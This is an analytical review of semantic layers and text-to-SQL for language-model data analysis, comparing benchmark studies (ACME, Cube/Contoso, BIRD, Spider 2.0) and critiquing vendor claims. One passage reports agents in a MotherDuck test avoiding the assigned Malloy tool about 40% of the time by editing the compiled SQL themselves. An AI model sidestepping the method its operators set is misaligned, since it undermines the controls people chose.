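-- Join first: returns 250 and 3
SELECT SUM(o.amount), COUNT(*)
FROM orders o
JOIN order_lines l ON l.order_id = o.order_id;

-- Aggregate first: returns 150 and 3
WITH line_counts AS (
  SELECT order_id, COUNT(*) AS n
  FROM order_lines
  GROUP BY order_id
)
SELECT SUM(o.amount), SUM(c.n)
FROM orders o
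LEFT JOIN line_counts c ON c.order_id = o.order_id;
```

Adding up only distinct amounts in the first query is unreliable because it treats orders with the same amount as one. It gives the correct $150 here, but if order B were also worth $100, it would return $100 instead of $200.

Semantic layers deal with fan-out in several ways. Ai's compiler calculates each quantity separately, at its own grain, and then joins the results to a list of the groups the user asked for. If it has no safe method for a request, it returns no query. Sidemantic, another semantic layer, can join first because it uses each order's primary key to count the order only once. Cube requires a primary key wherever someone defines a join, so it can handle repeated rows.

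MetricFlow itself blocks the risky join. It never joins a table to another where the shared key is a foreign key, because a foreign key value can appear in many rows. It therefore won't attach order lines to orders, but it will attach orders to order lines, since each line belongs to only one order. This lets users count order lines by the order's region.

Because of this rule, a request for net revenue by product returns an error. An error is the right response if the shop records only the amount of the whole order, since no join can recover how much of order A's $100 belongs to each of its two products. If the shop records an amount for every line, an analyst can define a second revenue metric on the order-lines table.

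All these protections depend on correct declarations about the data. Databricks lets an author declare that a join matches at most one row, which makes queries faster. Its documentation warns that the software doesn't check the declaration when a query runs, and that a false one produces incorrect results. The same could happen in MetricFlow if somebody declared order_id unique in the order-lines table. MetricFlow would then allow the join, and the total would be $250 again. None of the checks that dbt Labs lists for MetricFlow's generated SQL would find the duplicate keys. They cover whether tables and columns exist, whether the database supports the functions, and whether a join path is ambiguous.

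Testing on a small database may not reveal the problem either. If every order in the test data has one line, the wrong query and the right one return the same total. Ai therefore added rows to the test database that should not affect the answer. In one example, the simple join and the safe query both returned 2 on the original data, but the simple join returned 3 on the altered data. Ai also found that two of the 44 reference queries in the insurance benchmark, which serve as its official answers, could double count in this way.

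### What does determinism guarantee?

Compilation separates an uncertain step from a fixed one. Let q be the user's question, L the semantic layer, p the model's selection, v the version of the compiler and Q the SQL query. Then:

p ~ Pr(p | q, L)

Q = C(p, L, v)

In the first step, the model samples a selection from a probability distribution, so it may select something different if the user asks again. In the second, the compiler C is a function, so the same selection, definitions and compiler version always yield the same SQL. The selection may still not match what the user meant, a limit Ai states explicitly. The same SQL can also return a different number if the data has changed.

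A compiled layer applies the same refund rule whenever the model picks the same metric, whereas a model that writes its own SQL might leave out refunds on Monday and include them on Tuesday. A colleague checking the answer can also read a three-line selection instead of a whole query, although they need to know what the metric means.

In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) claim that a query is guaranteed to be correct if the model picks the right metric and dimensions, and that the semantic layer never silently returns wrong data. They both work for dbt Labs, which sells the product. The first claim holds only if the definitions and declared keys are correct and the model also gets the dates and filters right. The second is false whenever the model picks a valid metric that the user didn't mean.

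dbt Labs' *About MetricFlow* includes a sample metric whose label and description don't match its formula. The metric, food_revenue_per_customer, divides the revenue from food orders by the number of customers. But its label is "Food % of order total", and its description is "Revenue from food orders from returning customers". The formula doesn't calculate a percentage or exclude new customers. A model asked for the share of revenue from food might select this metric by its label and report dollars per customer as a percentage. This is a teaching example, but a company could create the same mismatch by editing a formula without updating its description.

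### What happens to questions outside the definitions?

The model can get only what the semantic layer defines. If it requests an undefined metric, the compiler has no formula to translate and returns an error. A request for a defined metric can also fail. For example, the shop's definition records order dates by day, so the compiler can't calculate net revenue by hour.

MetricFlow also limits queries to at most two joins between a metric and a dimension. In dbt Labs' example, orders link to customers, customers to countries, and countries to regions of the world. A user can split orders by country but not by world region, which would take a third join. dbt Labs set the limit because longer chains can create several routes to the same data. An analyst can get around it by adding the world region to the country table.

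Ganz and Perigaud ran into this limit in their test of 11 questions about an insurance company. Three of the questions needed too many joins on the original tables, so the semantic layer could not answer them. A language model then wrote three new tables that combined existing ones, along with their definitions, and the layer could express all 11 questions. A little data modelling can therefore extend coverage considerably. However, the new tables were made for those particular questions, so the test doesn't show how often an employee's next question would fall outside the definitions.

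The compiler reports a missing metric only if the model requests it. Suppose a user asks for profit and the layer contains only revenue metrics. The model may report that profit is undefined, but it may instead select net revenue as the closest match, and the compiler can't detect the substitution.

Text-to-SQL can attempt any question that the data might answer. Ganz and Perigaud therefore recommend the semantic layer for important figures and text-to-SQL for exploration that the definitions don't cover. Ai also expects companies to combine compilation with clarification, refusal or a less restricted method. Adding text-to-SQL as a fallback lets the system attempt more questions but brings back the silent errors that the layer was meant to prevent, so users need to know which method produced their number.

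### Ontop and ATHENA

Researchers were translating business concepts into SQL long before companies connected language models to their databases. In ontology-based data access, people query an ontology instead of the tables, and mappings link each of its terms to the data. *Ontop* (Calvanese, Cogrel and colleagues, 2017) describes an open-source system of this kind and uses the term "semantic layer" for what the system adds to a database.

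Their example is a hospital table of lung cancer patients. One column records the type of cancer as true or false, and another records the stage as a number. For non-small cell cancer, which the table marks as false, the number 4 means stage IIIa. The number 1 means stage I for that type but "Limited" for small cell cancer. Someone who wants the names of all patients at stage IIIa would have to know these codes to write the SQL. In Ontop, a mapping contains them:

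```
stage IIIa  <-  SELECT pid FROM tbl_patient
                WHERE stage = 4 AND type = false
```

The user writes a query for patients with a stage IIIa tumour in SPARQL, a language for querying ontologies. Ontop rewrites this as SQL, which returns one patient, Mary. The ontology also classifies both cancers as types of lung cancer, and lung cancer as a type of tumour, so a query for patients with tumours finds everyone even though the table has no tumour column.

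A MetricFlow definition has no such hierarchy of concepts. But in 2017 Ontop did not yet fully support aggregates such as sums and averages, which are the core of a metric layer. Its developers later rebuilt most of the program, partly to support aggregates. Users also had to write a formal query or build one with a visual tool, so Ontop didn't have to interpret ordinary language.

*ATHENA* (Saha, Floratou and colleagues, 2016) translated questions in ordinary language in two stages, first into a query over an ontology and then into SQL. In an example from the survey *Natural Language Interfaces to Data* (2022), ATHENA links the word "bonds" in a question to the concept ListedSecurity in a financial ontology, and that concept corresponds to a table in the database. *ATHENA++* (Sen, Lei and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to nested queries, in which one query depends on the result of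 another. "Which customers spent more than the average?" needs a nested query because the software has to calculate the average before comparing customers with it.

The survey classifies both systems as rule-based. As Ai describes it, ATHENA ranked several possible interpretations of a question before translating one into SQL, so it too could choose the wrong meaning and translate it accurately. Ai acknowledges that neither the graph of business concepts nor the fixed translation into SQL is new. In today's compiled layers, a language model does the matching that ATHENA did with rules. The model can handle far more ways of phrasing a question, but its matches are harder to trace than those made by written rules.

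## Do agents answer correctly more often when software writes the query?

In published tests, agents answer correctly more often when software writes the query, provided that the definitions cover the question. But the systems that used such software usually also had clearer tables or more information than the models that wrote SQL directly, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement comes from having software write the query. Much of the evidence comes from one set of questions about an imaginary insurance company, and most of the people who ran the tests work for companies that sell semantic layers or related products.

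### The ACME insurance benchmark

Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023), in *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, introduced the questions now known as the ACME benchmark. All three worked for data.world, a company whose products rely on ontologies. They took 13 of the 199 tables in a standard data model for property and casualty insurance. They entered a couple of rows of sample data into each table and wrote 43 questions, each with a reference query that gives the official answer.

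OpenAI's GPT-4 answered every question in two ways. In the first, it received the database schema and wrote SQL directly. In the second, it received an ontology of claims, policies, agents and so on, and wrote a query in SPARQL, which data.world's software translated into SQL using fixed mappings. GPT-4 wrote a whole query both times, but with the ontology it could use business terms and leave the tables and joins to the software.

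The researchers repeated the test over several weeks in 2023 and compared each result with the official answer. They ignored column names and order, but marked an answer wrong if a column was missing.

| Type of question | Example | Direct SQL | Through the ontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| List, up to four tables | Opening and closing dates of all claims | 25.5% | 71.1% |
| Calculation, up to four tables | Average time to settle a claim, by policy | 37.4% | 66.9% |
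| List, more than four tables | Payments and reserves for each claim | 0% | 35.7% |
| Calculation, more than four tables | Total loss on each policy | 0% | 38.5% |
| All 43 questions | | 16.7% | 54.2% |

GPT-4 never wrote a correct SQL query for 27 of the 43 questions. With the ontology, it failed every time on only five.

These failures include more than silent errors, because Sequeda and colleagues gave the same score to a query that crashed, one that took more than a minute, and one that returned a plausible wrong number. When they read the failed SQL, they found columns that didn't exist, which produce an error message, as well as filters on values that didn't occur in the data and incorrect joins.

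The ontology also gave GPT-4 information that the schema lacked. For example, GPT-4 took a column called Claim_Identifier for the claim number, which the database stores in company_claim_number. Clearer column names in the schema might have prevented that mistake without an ontology. Sequeda and colleagues acknowledge that a reader could call their result predictable, since the ontology contained all the context the model needed, but they wanted to measure how large the difference was.

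The benchmark's schema also lacks a table called Agreement, as did the 13 tables of 2023. That table normally links people to policies, as Muller-Molina (2026) points out in *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark*, which reports a perfect score for a competing system on 11 of the questions. Without the table, a model writing SQL had to guess how agents and policies were linked, whereas the ontology had a relation that led straight from a policy to the agent who sold it. Some of the ontology's advantage probably came from that relation.

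### Checking the query against the ontology

When GPT-4 failed with the ontology, its query usually started and ended in the right place but took a wrong path between the two, or followed a relation backwards. *Increasing the LLM Accuracy for Question Answering* (Allemang and Sequeda, 2024) describes software built to catch such mistakes before the query runs.

Suppose a user asks for all the policies that an agent sold. In the ontology, the relation soldByAgent leads from a policy to an agent. If GPT-4 writes a query that reverses this relation, the software detects the mismatch and describes it in a sentence. The software sends the query and the description back to GPT-4, which rewrites the query. If the query still fails after three rounds, the system reports that it doesn't know the answer.

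With this procedure, 72.6% of answers were correct, 8% were "unknown" and 19.4% were wrong. Allemang and Sequeda calculate an improvement of almost 30 points over a baseline of 42.9%, the share of queries that passed the check at the first attempt and gave a correct answer. That baseline may be too low, since it leaves out any correct query that the check rejected by mistake. The improvement is about 18 points over the 54.2% in the earlier study, which had no check.

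Part of the improvement had little to do with meaning. About 30% of the faults the software reported concerned the form of the output, such as an internal identifier where a reader would expect a name or number.

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because newer models write much better SQL than GPT-4 did. The "unknown" category is still useful, though. The 2023 study graded answers only as right or wrong, so a system that admitted failure would have scored no better than one that made up a number.

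### dbt Labs' comparison of direct SQL with a compiled layer

dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer, first tried its product on the benchmark in November 2023. dbt Labs' *Semantic Layer as the Data Interface for LLMs* explains that the team chose the 11 questions that required a calculation but few tables, because people were most likely to ask a semantic layer questions of that kind. The layer could express eight of the 11, and GPT-4 answered those eight correctly 83% of the time.

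In April 2026, Ganz and Perigaud published a new comparison on the same 11 questions. They ran each question 20 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, or 220 runs for each model and method. For direct SQL, the model received the whole schema. For the semantic layer, the model chose metrics and dimensions, and MetricFlow wrote the SQL.

| Original tables | Sonnet 4.6, direct SQL | Sonnet 4.6, layer | GPT-5.3 Codex, direct SQL | GPT-5.3 Codex, layer |
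|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight questions the layer covered | 62.5% | 100% | 51.2% | 100% |
| Three questions it didn't cover | 70.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| All 11 questions | 64.5% | 72.7% | 64.5% | 72.7% |

The layer scored 72.7% overall because it covered eight of the 11 questions, and both models answered those eight correctly in every run. Neither model could answer the other three, which needed more joins than MetricFlow allows.

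When writing SQL directly, GPT-5.3 Codex answered those three questions correctly every time, but it was right only about half the time on the questions the layer covered. So a question that a semantic layer can't handle isn't necessarily hard for a model.

According to dbt Labs' *Repeated runs on selected models*, counting the three uncovered questions would unfairly lower the layer's accuracy. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring how reliable the layer's answers are, but less reasonable for estimating how many of a company's employees' questions it will answer. Since dbt Labs chose the type of question that best suited its product, even eight out of 11 may be higher than the coverage a company would get without further work.

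### How much of the gain comes from better tables?

Ganz and Perigaud tested both methods again after adding the three combined tables that let the layer cover all 11 questions, so readers can compare the effect of data modelling with that of the semantic layer.

| Model and tables | Direct SQL | Semantic layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, remodelled tables | 90.0% | 98.2% |
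| GPT-5.3 Codex, original tables | 64.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, remodelled tables | 84.1% | 100% |

With Sonnet, the new tables alone raised the accuracy of direct SQL from 64.5% to 90.0%. Adding the semantic layer raised accuracy to 98.2%, so the tables account for about three quarters of the total gain.

With GPT-5.3 Codex, the tables contributed more than the layer in either order, but the size of the gap depended on which was added first. When the tables came first, they added 19.6 points and the layer added another 15.9. When the layer came first, it added 8.2 points and the tables added another 27.3.

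dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* confirms that the new tables were made for these 11 questions. Tables that a data team designed without knowing the questions would probably help less. The new tables may also have supplied the missing link between people and policies, in which case part of the 25.5-point gain came from repairing a gap in the test. Clearer tables were also not enough for every model, since GPT-5.2, a slightly older one, scored only 68% when it wrote SQL for the remodelled tables.

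The estimate of the layer's own effect is also uncertain. One question out of 11 is worth 9.1 points, so Sonnet's gain of 8.2 points, or 18 more correct runs out of 220, could come from a single question. The gain also combines the effect of compilation with the effect of having metric definitions. The model that used the layer could draw on the metrics' names, descriptions and formulas, while the model that wrote SQL had only the tables and their relationships. A fairer test of compilation would give both models the same definitions.

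### Did the layer ever return a wrong number?

Ganz and Perigaud write that when the semantic layer can answer a question, "it gets it right", and that it never silently returns wrong data. Their results contradict the first claim. After they added the new tables, the layer covered all 11 questions, but Sonnet scored 98.2%, so about four of its 220 runs failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 did worse, answering about 87% of the covered questions correctly in a preliminary test on the original tables, at both low and maximum reasoning effort. A model that missed the same one of eight questions nearly every time would get about this score. More reasoning didn't help, so the errors were probably not random slips.

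Some of these failures may have been silent. An invalid request would have produced an error message, but a wrong metric or a missing dimension would have produced a wrong or incomplete result without warning. Ganz and Perigaud don't describe the failed runs, and all of these outcomes count the same in an accuracy score. The scores therefore don't support the claim that the layer is never silently wrong.

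The benchmark shows how a silent error could arise. dbt's metric for total loss adds loss payments and loss reserves, according to the documentation of SLayer, a tool that can import dbt's definitions. This matches the official answer to a question about total loss by claim number. But the original benchmark also has a loss question that dbt Labs didn't use. That question defines loss as the sum of four amounts, including expense payments and expense reserves. A model that picked the total-loss metric for it because of the metric's name would get a valid query, but the answer would be too low for any policy with expenses.

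### Letting the model choose only from approved options

In August 2026, Ai tested a more restrictive design on the full set of ACME questions. In this design, which Ai calls bounded semantic planning, the model plans the query by choosing from a limited list and can't write any of the SQL.

One question asks for the total premiums and total loss on each policy that agent 2 sold, along with the policy holder. The query has to use the table of people's roles twice, once for the seller and once for the holder, and to add up premiums and losses separately to avoid fan-out. The system handles the question in five steps:

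1. The model marks the relevant words in the question, such as "total premiums", "policy holder" and "2".
2. Software matches these words to approved concepts and metrics, and finds the approved routes between them.
3. The model reads descriptions of the routes and chooses from the list. One route from policies to premiums goes through the policy's coverage, for instance, and another goes through its location.
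4. Software checks the plan, for example to see whether it leaves out a quantity that the question mentions. If the plan fails, the model gets one new attempt and is told the reason.
5. The compiler turns the approved plan into SQL.

For comparison, the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote SQL directly from the schema. Each system answered every question three times. The main results cover 38 questions:

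| Outcome | Direct SQL | Bounded planning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly in all three runs | 21 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Questions answered correctly at least once | 31 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Correct runs | 78 of 114 | 113 of 114 |
| Runs with a wrong result | 29 of 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Runs that were right only because of the test data | 7 of 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Refusals | 0 of 114 | 1 of 114 |

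The seven runs in the fifth row returned the official answer, but a language model judge concluded from their SQL that they would give wrong answers on other data. Ai didn't run them on other data to check. Counting all seven as correct would raise direct SQL's score only from 21 questions to 22.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. Bounded planning was reliable on 16 questions where direct SQL wasn't, and there were no questions where the reverse was true. If the two systems were equally good, so that each of the 16 was like a coin toss, the probability of such a one-sided result in either direction would be

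2 × (1/2)¹⁶ ≈ 0.00003.

This calculation applies only to these questions. It can't show that the system would do as well at another company.

Ai started with the 44 questions in the files Sequeda and colleagues published, one more than they reported, and excluded six after seeing the systems' outputs. Two had official answers that could double count, three had reference queries that didn't work properly in the database program Ai used, and one involved a dispute about extra columns. These are sensible reasons, but a researcher who decides on exclusions after seeing the outputs can favour one system without meaning to. On all 44 questions, bounded planning was right every time on 38 and direct SQL on 22, so including the six questions reduces bounded planning's lead from 42 percentage points to 36.

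A more serious problem is that Ai improved the compiler and the other software while looking at the benchmark's questions, so rules that seem general may fit these questions unusually well. Ai acknowledges this and makes no claim about other data, since the study has no set of unseen questions. Other researchers also can't repeat the whole experiment, because Ai didn't preserve the databases or the exact version of the code.

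Bounded planning also had more information than direct SQL. It had a hand-written model of the business that distinguished sellers from holders, defined the metrics and marked the joins that could repeat rows, while direct SQL had only the schema. Direct SQL also couldn't refuse or try again, whereas bounded planning made a second attempt in ten runs and produced a query in nine of them. Ai concludes that the complete system works better, but explicitly doesn't attribute the gain to the compiler alone.

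MotherDuck, which sells a cloud data warehouse, found some contrary evidence. In its test, agents that received snippets of SQL as context scored 100%. Agents that had to use Malloy, a modelling language that compiles to SQL, reached 95% in their best run and used more tokens. In early runs, these agents avoided Malloy about 40% of the time by compiling a query, reading the resulting SQL and editing it themselves.

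Malloy was at a disadvantage because models have seen far less of it in training than SQL. Choosing a metric from a list is also easier than writing in an unfamiliar language. Still, the result suggests that a model with the right information may not need a compiler to answer correctly.

### An agent that uses the compiler only to explore

The agent in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* combines both methods and was run on a much larger test, *Spider 2.0-Snow*. The test contains 547 tasks on company-style databases with hundreds of columns and obscure names. Using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the agent answered 515 of them correctly (94.2%), the third-best result on the public leaderboard.

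The agent can't look at the schema directly. It requests metrics and dimensions from a semantic layer, whose compiler returns the SQL and five rows of the result. The agent can repeat this up to 20 times to learn which columns and joins it needs. It then writes the final query itself, because the compiler can't express many of the calculations that the tasks require. The layer's definitions guide that query, but nothing guarantees that the query follows them.

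The developers, two of whom work for the software company DAQUV, compare their result with those of agents without a semantic layer, which scored between 2% and 31%. Those agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the developers report no score for Gemini 3 Pro without the layer. Accuracy also fell substantially when they switched off the model's extended reasoning. The gap of more than 60 points therefore reflects a better model as well as the semantic layer.

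Omni, which sells a reporting tool with a semantic layer, compared its product with a coding agent that had the same layer, with and without a detailed playbook, and with one that wrote raw SQL. Omni reports that its product did best, but attributes this more to the surrounding software than to the layer alone. That software includes a second agent that reviews the work before the user sees it.

The DAQUV developers also warn about fitting the semantic layer to the test. When an agent fails a task, the easiest remedy is often to improve a description in the layer. A general improvement, such as "amounts are in US dollars and include tax", raises the score and is likely to help a company's employees with future questions. Adding "to find the best-selling product of 2022, add up this column and ignore returns" also raises the score, but it comes close to giving away an answer and is unlikely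 to help employees.

A semantic layer may score well because it was tuned to the test questions. MotherDuck's *The Surprising Truth About AI-Native Semantic Layers* describes reaching 100% on the DABStep benchmark by having a strong model read the wrong answers and revise the layer until none remained. In its 2023 test, dbt Labs found that adding one description moved several questions from 0% correct to 100%. That description may have been ordinary good documentation, but a test on the same questions can't establish that. Researchers would need to finish the layer first and then test it on questions its builders had never seen.

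### Wrong answers and refusals

An accuracy score treats a refusal and a wrong number as equally bad, although only the wrong number can mislead anyone. Two of the ACME studies report the outcomes separately:

| System | Correct | No answer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with an ontology check (Allemang and Sequeda) | 73% | 8% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct SQL (Ai) | 68% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, bounded planning (Ai) | 99% | 1% | 0% |

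The seven runs that Ai's judge considered right only by luck make up the remaining 6% in the second row. The GPT-4 row isn't directly comparable with the others because the model and scoring were different. Within Ai's study, the difference is clear. Direct SQL always gave an answer, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

*AgentOnto* (2026) found even more silent errors in a test with 606 requests, some of which a system should not have answered. Several published text-to-SQL methods returned a result for more than 92% of the requests, but 44% to 56.5% of requests ended in a silent error. The paper's own system, which uses an ontology to guide the analysis, had a silent error rate of 5.5%.

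A system that refuses whenever its definitions run out will also refuse questions that a model could have answered. dbt Labs' three uncovered questions make it possible to estimate when a fallback to direct SQL is worthwhile. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c, where c is the harm that a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a correct one. On those three questions, Sonnet was right 70% of the time. If its other runs all returned wrong numbers, the average value of letting it try was

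0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × c.

This is positive only if c is below about 2.3. It may well be lower than that for a rough figure in an informal discussion, so the fallback makes sense there. For a number in a company's published accounts, c is likely to be far higher, and a refusal is better. With GPT-5.3 Codex, which got all three questions right every time, the fallback would have been better than a refusal at any value of c.

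Nobody knows these percentages in advance for a new question. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) notes that direct SQL has no built-in way to detect that certain joins are problematic, so an agent using it attempts the questions it will get wrong as readily as the ones it will get right.

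## How much does it help simply to give the model the definitions as text?

A short document of definitions can make a model much more accurate when questions depend on conventions missing from the schema. In the most direct recent test, such a document raised accuracy by 17 to 23 percentage points, although the models still got almost a third of the questions wrong. Written descriptions seem to add much less when a database is small and its tables have clear names.

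### The Cube study

*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (April 2026), by Rumiantsau and Fokeev of the semantic-layer vendor Cube, uses 100 questions about Contoso, a Microsoft sample database for a fictional retailer. The database has 25 tables and covers sales from 2007 to 2009. The questions range from simple totals to requests with ambiguous business terms.

Three models answered every question twice, first with only the schema and then with the schema and a document of about 9,000 characters. An analyst had written the document by hand, in the style of notes for a new colleague. It explained which sales table to use for which kind of question, gave formulas for metrics such as gross margin and return rate, and listed quirks of the data. The models were free to ignore it. They had one attempt each time, with no tools and no chance to look at the result before answering.

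Another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the result matched the reference query's result. It accepted harmless differences, such as 0.25 instead of 25%. One question was excluded because its reference query ran out of memory, which left 99.

| Model | Schema alone | With the document | Questions fixed | Questions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
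| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

A question is "fixed" if the model got it wrong with the schema alone and right with the document, and "broken" if the reverse happened.

Because each model answered the same questions both ways, Rumiantsau and Fokeev could use McNemar's test, which ignores the questions where the outcome stayed the same. For Opus 4.7, the outcome changed on 27 questions, and 22 of those changes were improvements. If each change were a coin toss, as in the calculation for Ai's study, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 5, in either direction, would be

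2 × [C(27,0) + C(27,1) + … + C(27,5)] / 2²⁷ ≈ 0.0015,

where C(27,k) is the number of ways to pick k questions out of 27. The same calculation gives about 0.0005 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.00003 for GPT-5.4, so chance is a poor explanation for the gains.

The three models scored within one point of each other with the document and within five points without it. Rumiantsau and Fokeev call the scores with the document statistically indistinguishable, but the scores without it were too. One likely reason for the similar scores is that all three models lacked the same information, such as that "sales" at this retailer normally means online sales, and all three could read it in the document.

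With so few questions, each score also has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction, so the test could easily miss a real difference of five. Models with equal scores can still differ on which questions they get right. With the document, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both got 68 questions right, but each got eight right that the other got wrong.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev conclude that a company without written definitions can't make up for the lack by switching to a stronger model. Their evidence supports this for the three models they tested, but those were close in ability, so it doesn't show how a much stronger model would do.

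### Which errors did the document remove?

Most of the improvement came from a few kinds of mistake.

| Subject | Typical mistake with the schema alone | Rule in the document |
|---|---|---|
| "Sales", with no channel named | Using the wrong sales table | Use the table of online sales |
| Stock | Adding up the stock recorded on every date | Take the latest record for each product and store |
| Discounts | Treating promotion number 1 as a discount | Number 1 means "no discount" |
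| "Last quarter" | Counting back from today and finding no data | Count back from 31 December 2009 |
| Return rate | Using a plausible approximation | Divide the quantity returned by the quantity sold |

The stock table is a snapshot table, so adding up its rows counts the same goods again for every date. Contoso's data covers about a thousand days, and the models' stock figures came out roughly a thousand times too large.

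Rumiantsau and Fokeev describe these as failures that users can't detect from the output. That is true when the model uses the wrong sales table, because online sales look as plausible as total sales. But an empty answer about last quarter is obviously wrong, and a shop manager would probably notice a thousandfold error in the stock. Rumiantsau and Fokeev don't count how many of the errors were silent.

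The models still failed roughly 30% of the questions. Some of these required calculations that the document didn't define, such as percentiles, correlations and rankings with a threshold. Others needed long queries, in which a small mistake changes the shape of the result. A few were worded ambiguously, and the model interpreted them differently from the person who wrote the reference query. Rumiantsau and Fokeev think a longer document would fix all of these failures, but they didn't test one. A longer document could supply a missing formula, but it wouldn't necessarily resolve ambiguous wording.

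They don't explain why each model, when given the document, missed between four and eight questions that it answered correctly without it. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of the changes, both gains and losses, are probably random. In other cases, the document may have misled the model.

### Would a company see the same gain?

The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of questions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev deliberately included questions that depend on Contoso's conventions, some of which a model with only the schema couldn't know. A test with a larger share of these questions would have shown a larger gain. Since that share is unknown at real companies, the gain of 17 to 23 points can't be applied directly to any particular company.

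The analyst who wrote the document also had the advantage of knowing the database, and may have seen drafts of the questions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev say only that the analyst had not seen them "in their final form", and they acknowledge that someone who had seen no questions might have left out some of the rules that mattered. People at a company are in that position, because they write definitions before they know what their colleagues will ask.

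The choice of judge is less of a problem. Sonnet 4.6 might favour answers from Claude models, but it judged both conditions, so a general bias towards Claude shouldn't create a difference between them. GPT-5.4, the one model from another company, gained the most. A check by human experts would still be useful, because a judge that sees the SQL could grade a query more leniently if it resembles the reference.

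Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable*, the company's announcement of the study, describes the document as an afternoon's work for an analyst. That may be accurate for Contoso, an imaginary retailer whose definitions nobody disputes. At a real company, agreeing on what revenue means can take far longer than writing it down, and Cube warns in the same announcement that a better model won't help a team that hasn't agreed.

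The study tested a plain document, which a company can write without buying anything from Cube. Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that their result is a lower bound on what a compiled layer, such as Cube's product, could achieve, but they didn't test one, and the claim doesn't follow from their results. A compiled layer can enforce a definition that a model might ignore, but it couldn't perform many of the calculations that the document didn't cover, such as correlations, until somebody defined them.

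### A drug company's safety database

An earlier study, *Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation* (Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger gain. It tested GPT-4, now an old model, on a database of reported side effects at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which has more than 500 tables. (Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite the study but mistakenly credit it to Bayer.) The 60 questions came from logs of what the database's users had asked, so they are closer to real work than most benchmark questions.

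The researchers compared three sources of information. The first was the full schema, a 290-page file. The second added a business document with a glossary, rules and descriptions of 33 important tables. The third was a schema cut down to the 33 tables that the reference queries needed, without the business document.

| Information | Correct | Nearly correct | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full schema | 5 | 8 | 47 |
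| Full schema and business document | 47 | 8 | 5 |
| Schema of 33 tables only | 6 | 24 | 30 |

The business document raised the share of correct queries from 8.3% to 78.3%. Without it, removing irrelevant tables often brought GPT-4 close to a correct query but seldom produced one. For example, one user wanted to know how many follow-up letters had gone out to patients. The database stores these letters as attachments to a case, with "FU Attempt" in the classification, rather than in their own table. GPT-4 could not work this out from the schema, and a person new to the company would probably have failed too.

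This large gain is partly due to how the system gave GPT-4 information. For each question, software searched the files and gave it only the seven best-matching passages, each about 1,000 characters long. The schema was 290 pages long, so GPT-4 may often not have seen the table it needed. Current models can read much more text at once. In the Cube study, where the models received the whole schema, the gain was far smaller.

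The business document may also have suited the questions unusually well. Painter and colleagues chose the 33 tables for the cut-down schema by looking at the reference queries, and the business document also describes 33 essential tables. If these are the same tables, whoever wrote the document had a good idea of which ones the questions would need. The study's p-values don't help much, because the researchers calculated one for each source of information instead of comparing the sources. But an increase from 5 correct answers to 47 is too large to be an accident.

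### BIRD's one-sentence hints

The best-known early evidence comes from the BIRD benchmark. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, supplied hints with its questions. In a basketball database, for example, a hint explains that the code C in the position column stands for "center". They tested models and people with and without the hints:

| | Without hints | With hints |
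|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, a small model | 7.06% | 12.89% |
| ChatGPT | 26.77% | 39.30% |
| Claude 2 | 34.60% | 49.02% |
| GPT-4 | 34.88% | 54.89% |
| People | 72.37% | 92.96% |

All of these models are now obsolete, but the last row shows that people gained about as much from the hints as GPT-4 did. This suggests that the hints contained facts that even a skilled reader couldn't infer from the database, so a more capable model would have needed at least some of them too.

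However, a BIRD hint is easier to use than a semantic layer. The annotators recorded the facts that each reference query relied on, so the model received only the information it needed for that question. Someone writing company-wide definitions has to anticipate questions, and the model then has to find the relevant definition among many others. The hints also mostly explained stored values rather than metrics. About 70% of BIRD's questions required an explanation of stored values, such as C meaning "center", while 24% required specialist knowledge, such as how to calculate a financial indicator.

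Even a hint written for a specific question didn't guarantee a correct answer. Li and colleagues examined 500 of ChatGPT's errors and found that it had misunderstood the hint in 17.6% of them. In one case, the hint wrote an average as DIVIDE(SUM(spent), COUNT(spent)), and ChatGPT copied this into its query although it isn't valid SQL. Today's models rarely make mistakes this crude, but they can still misapply a definition.

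### Errors in BIRD's answer key

BIRD's official answers are often wrong, which makes any score on it hard to interpret. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examined Mini-Dev, a widely used subset of BIRD. An AI agent flagged suspicious examples, and human SQL experts made the final decisions, finding problems in 263 of 498 examples (52.8%). An earlier audit had found problems in 32.3%.

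The 52.8% includes questions with several reasonable interpretations, so it isn't the share of reference queries that return a wrong number. The most common problem, found in 152 examples, was annotators misunderstanding the data or the schema. In one database, they marked a column as not useful, although it distinguishes schools from school districts. Several reference queries about schools don't filter on that column, so they can treat districts as schools.

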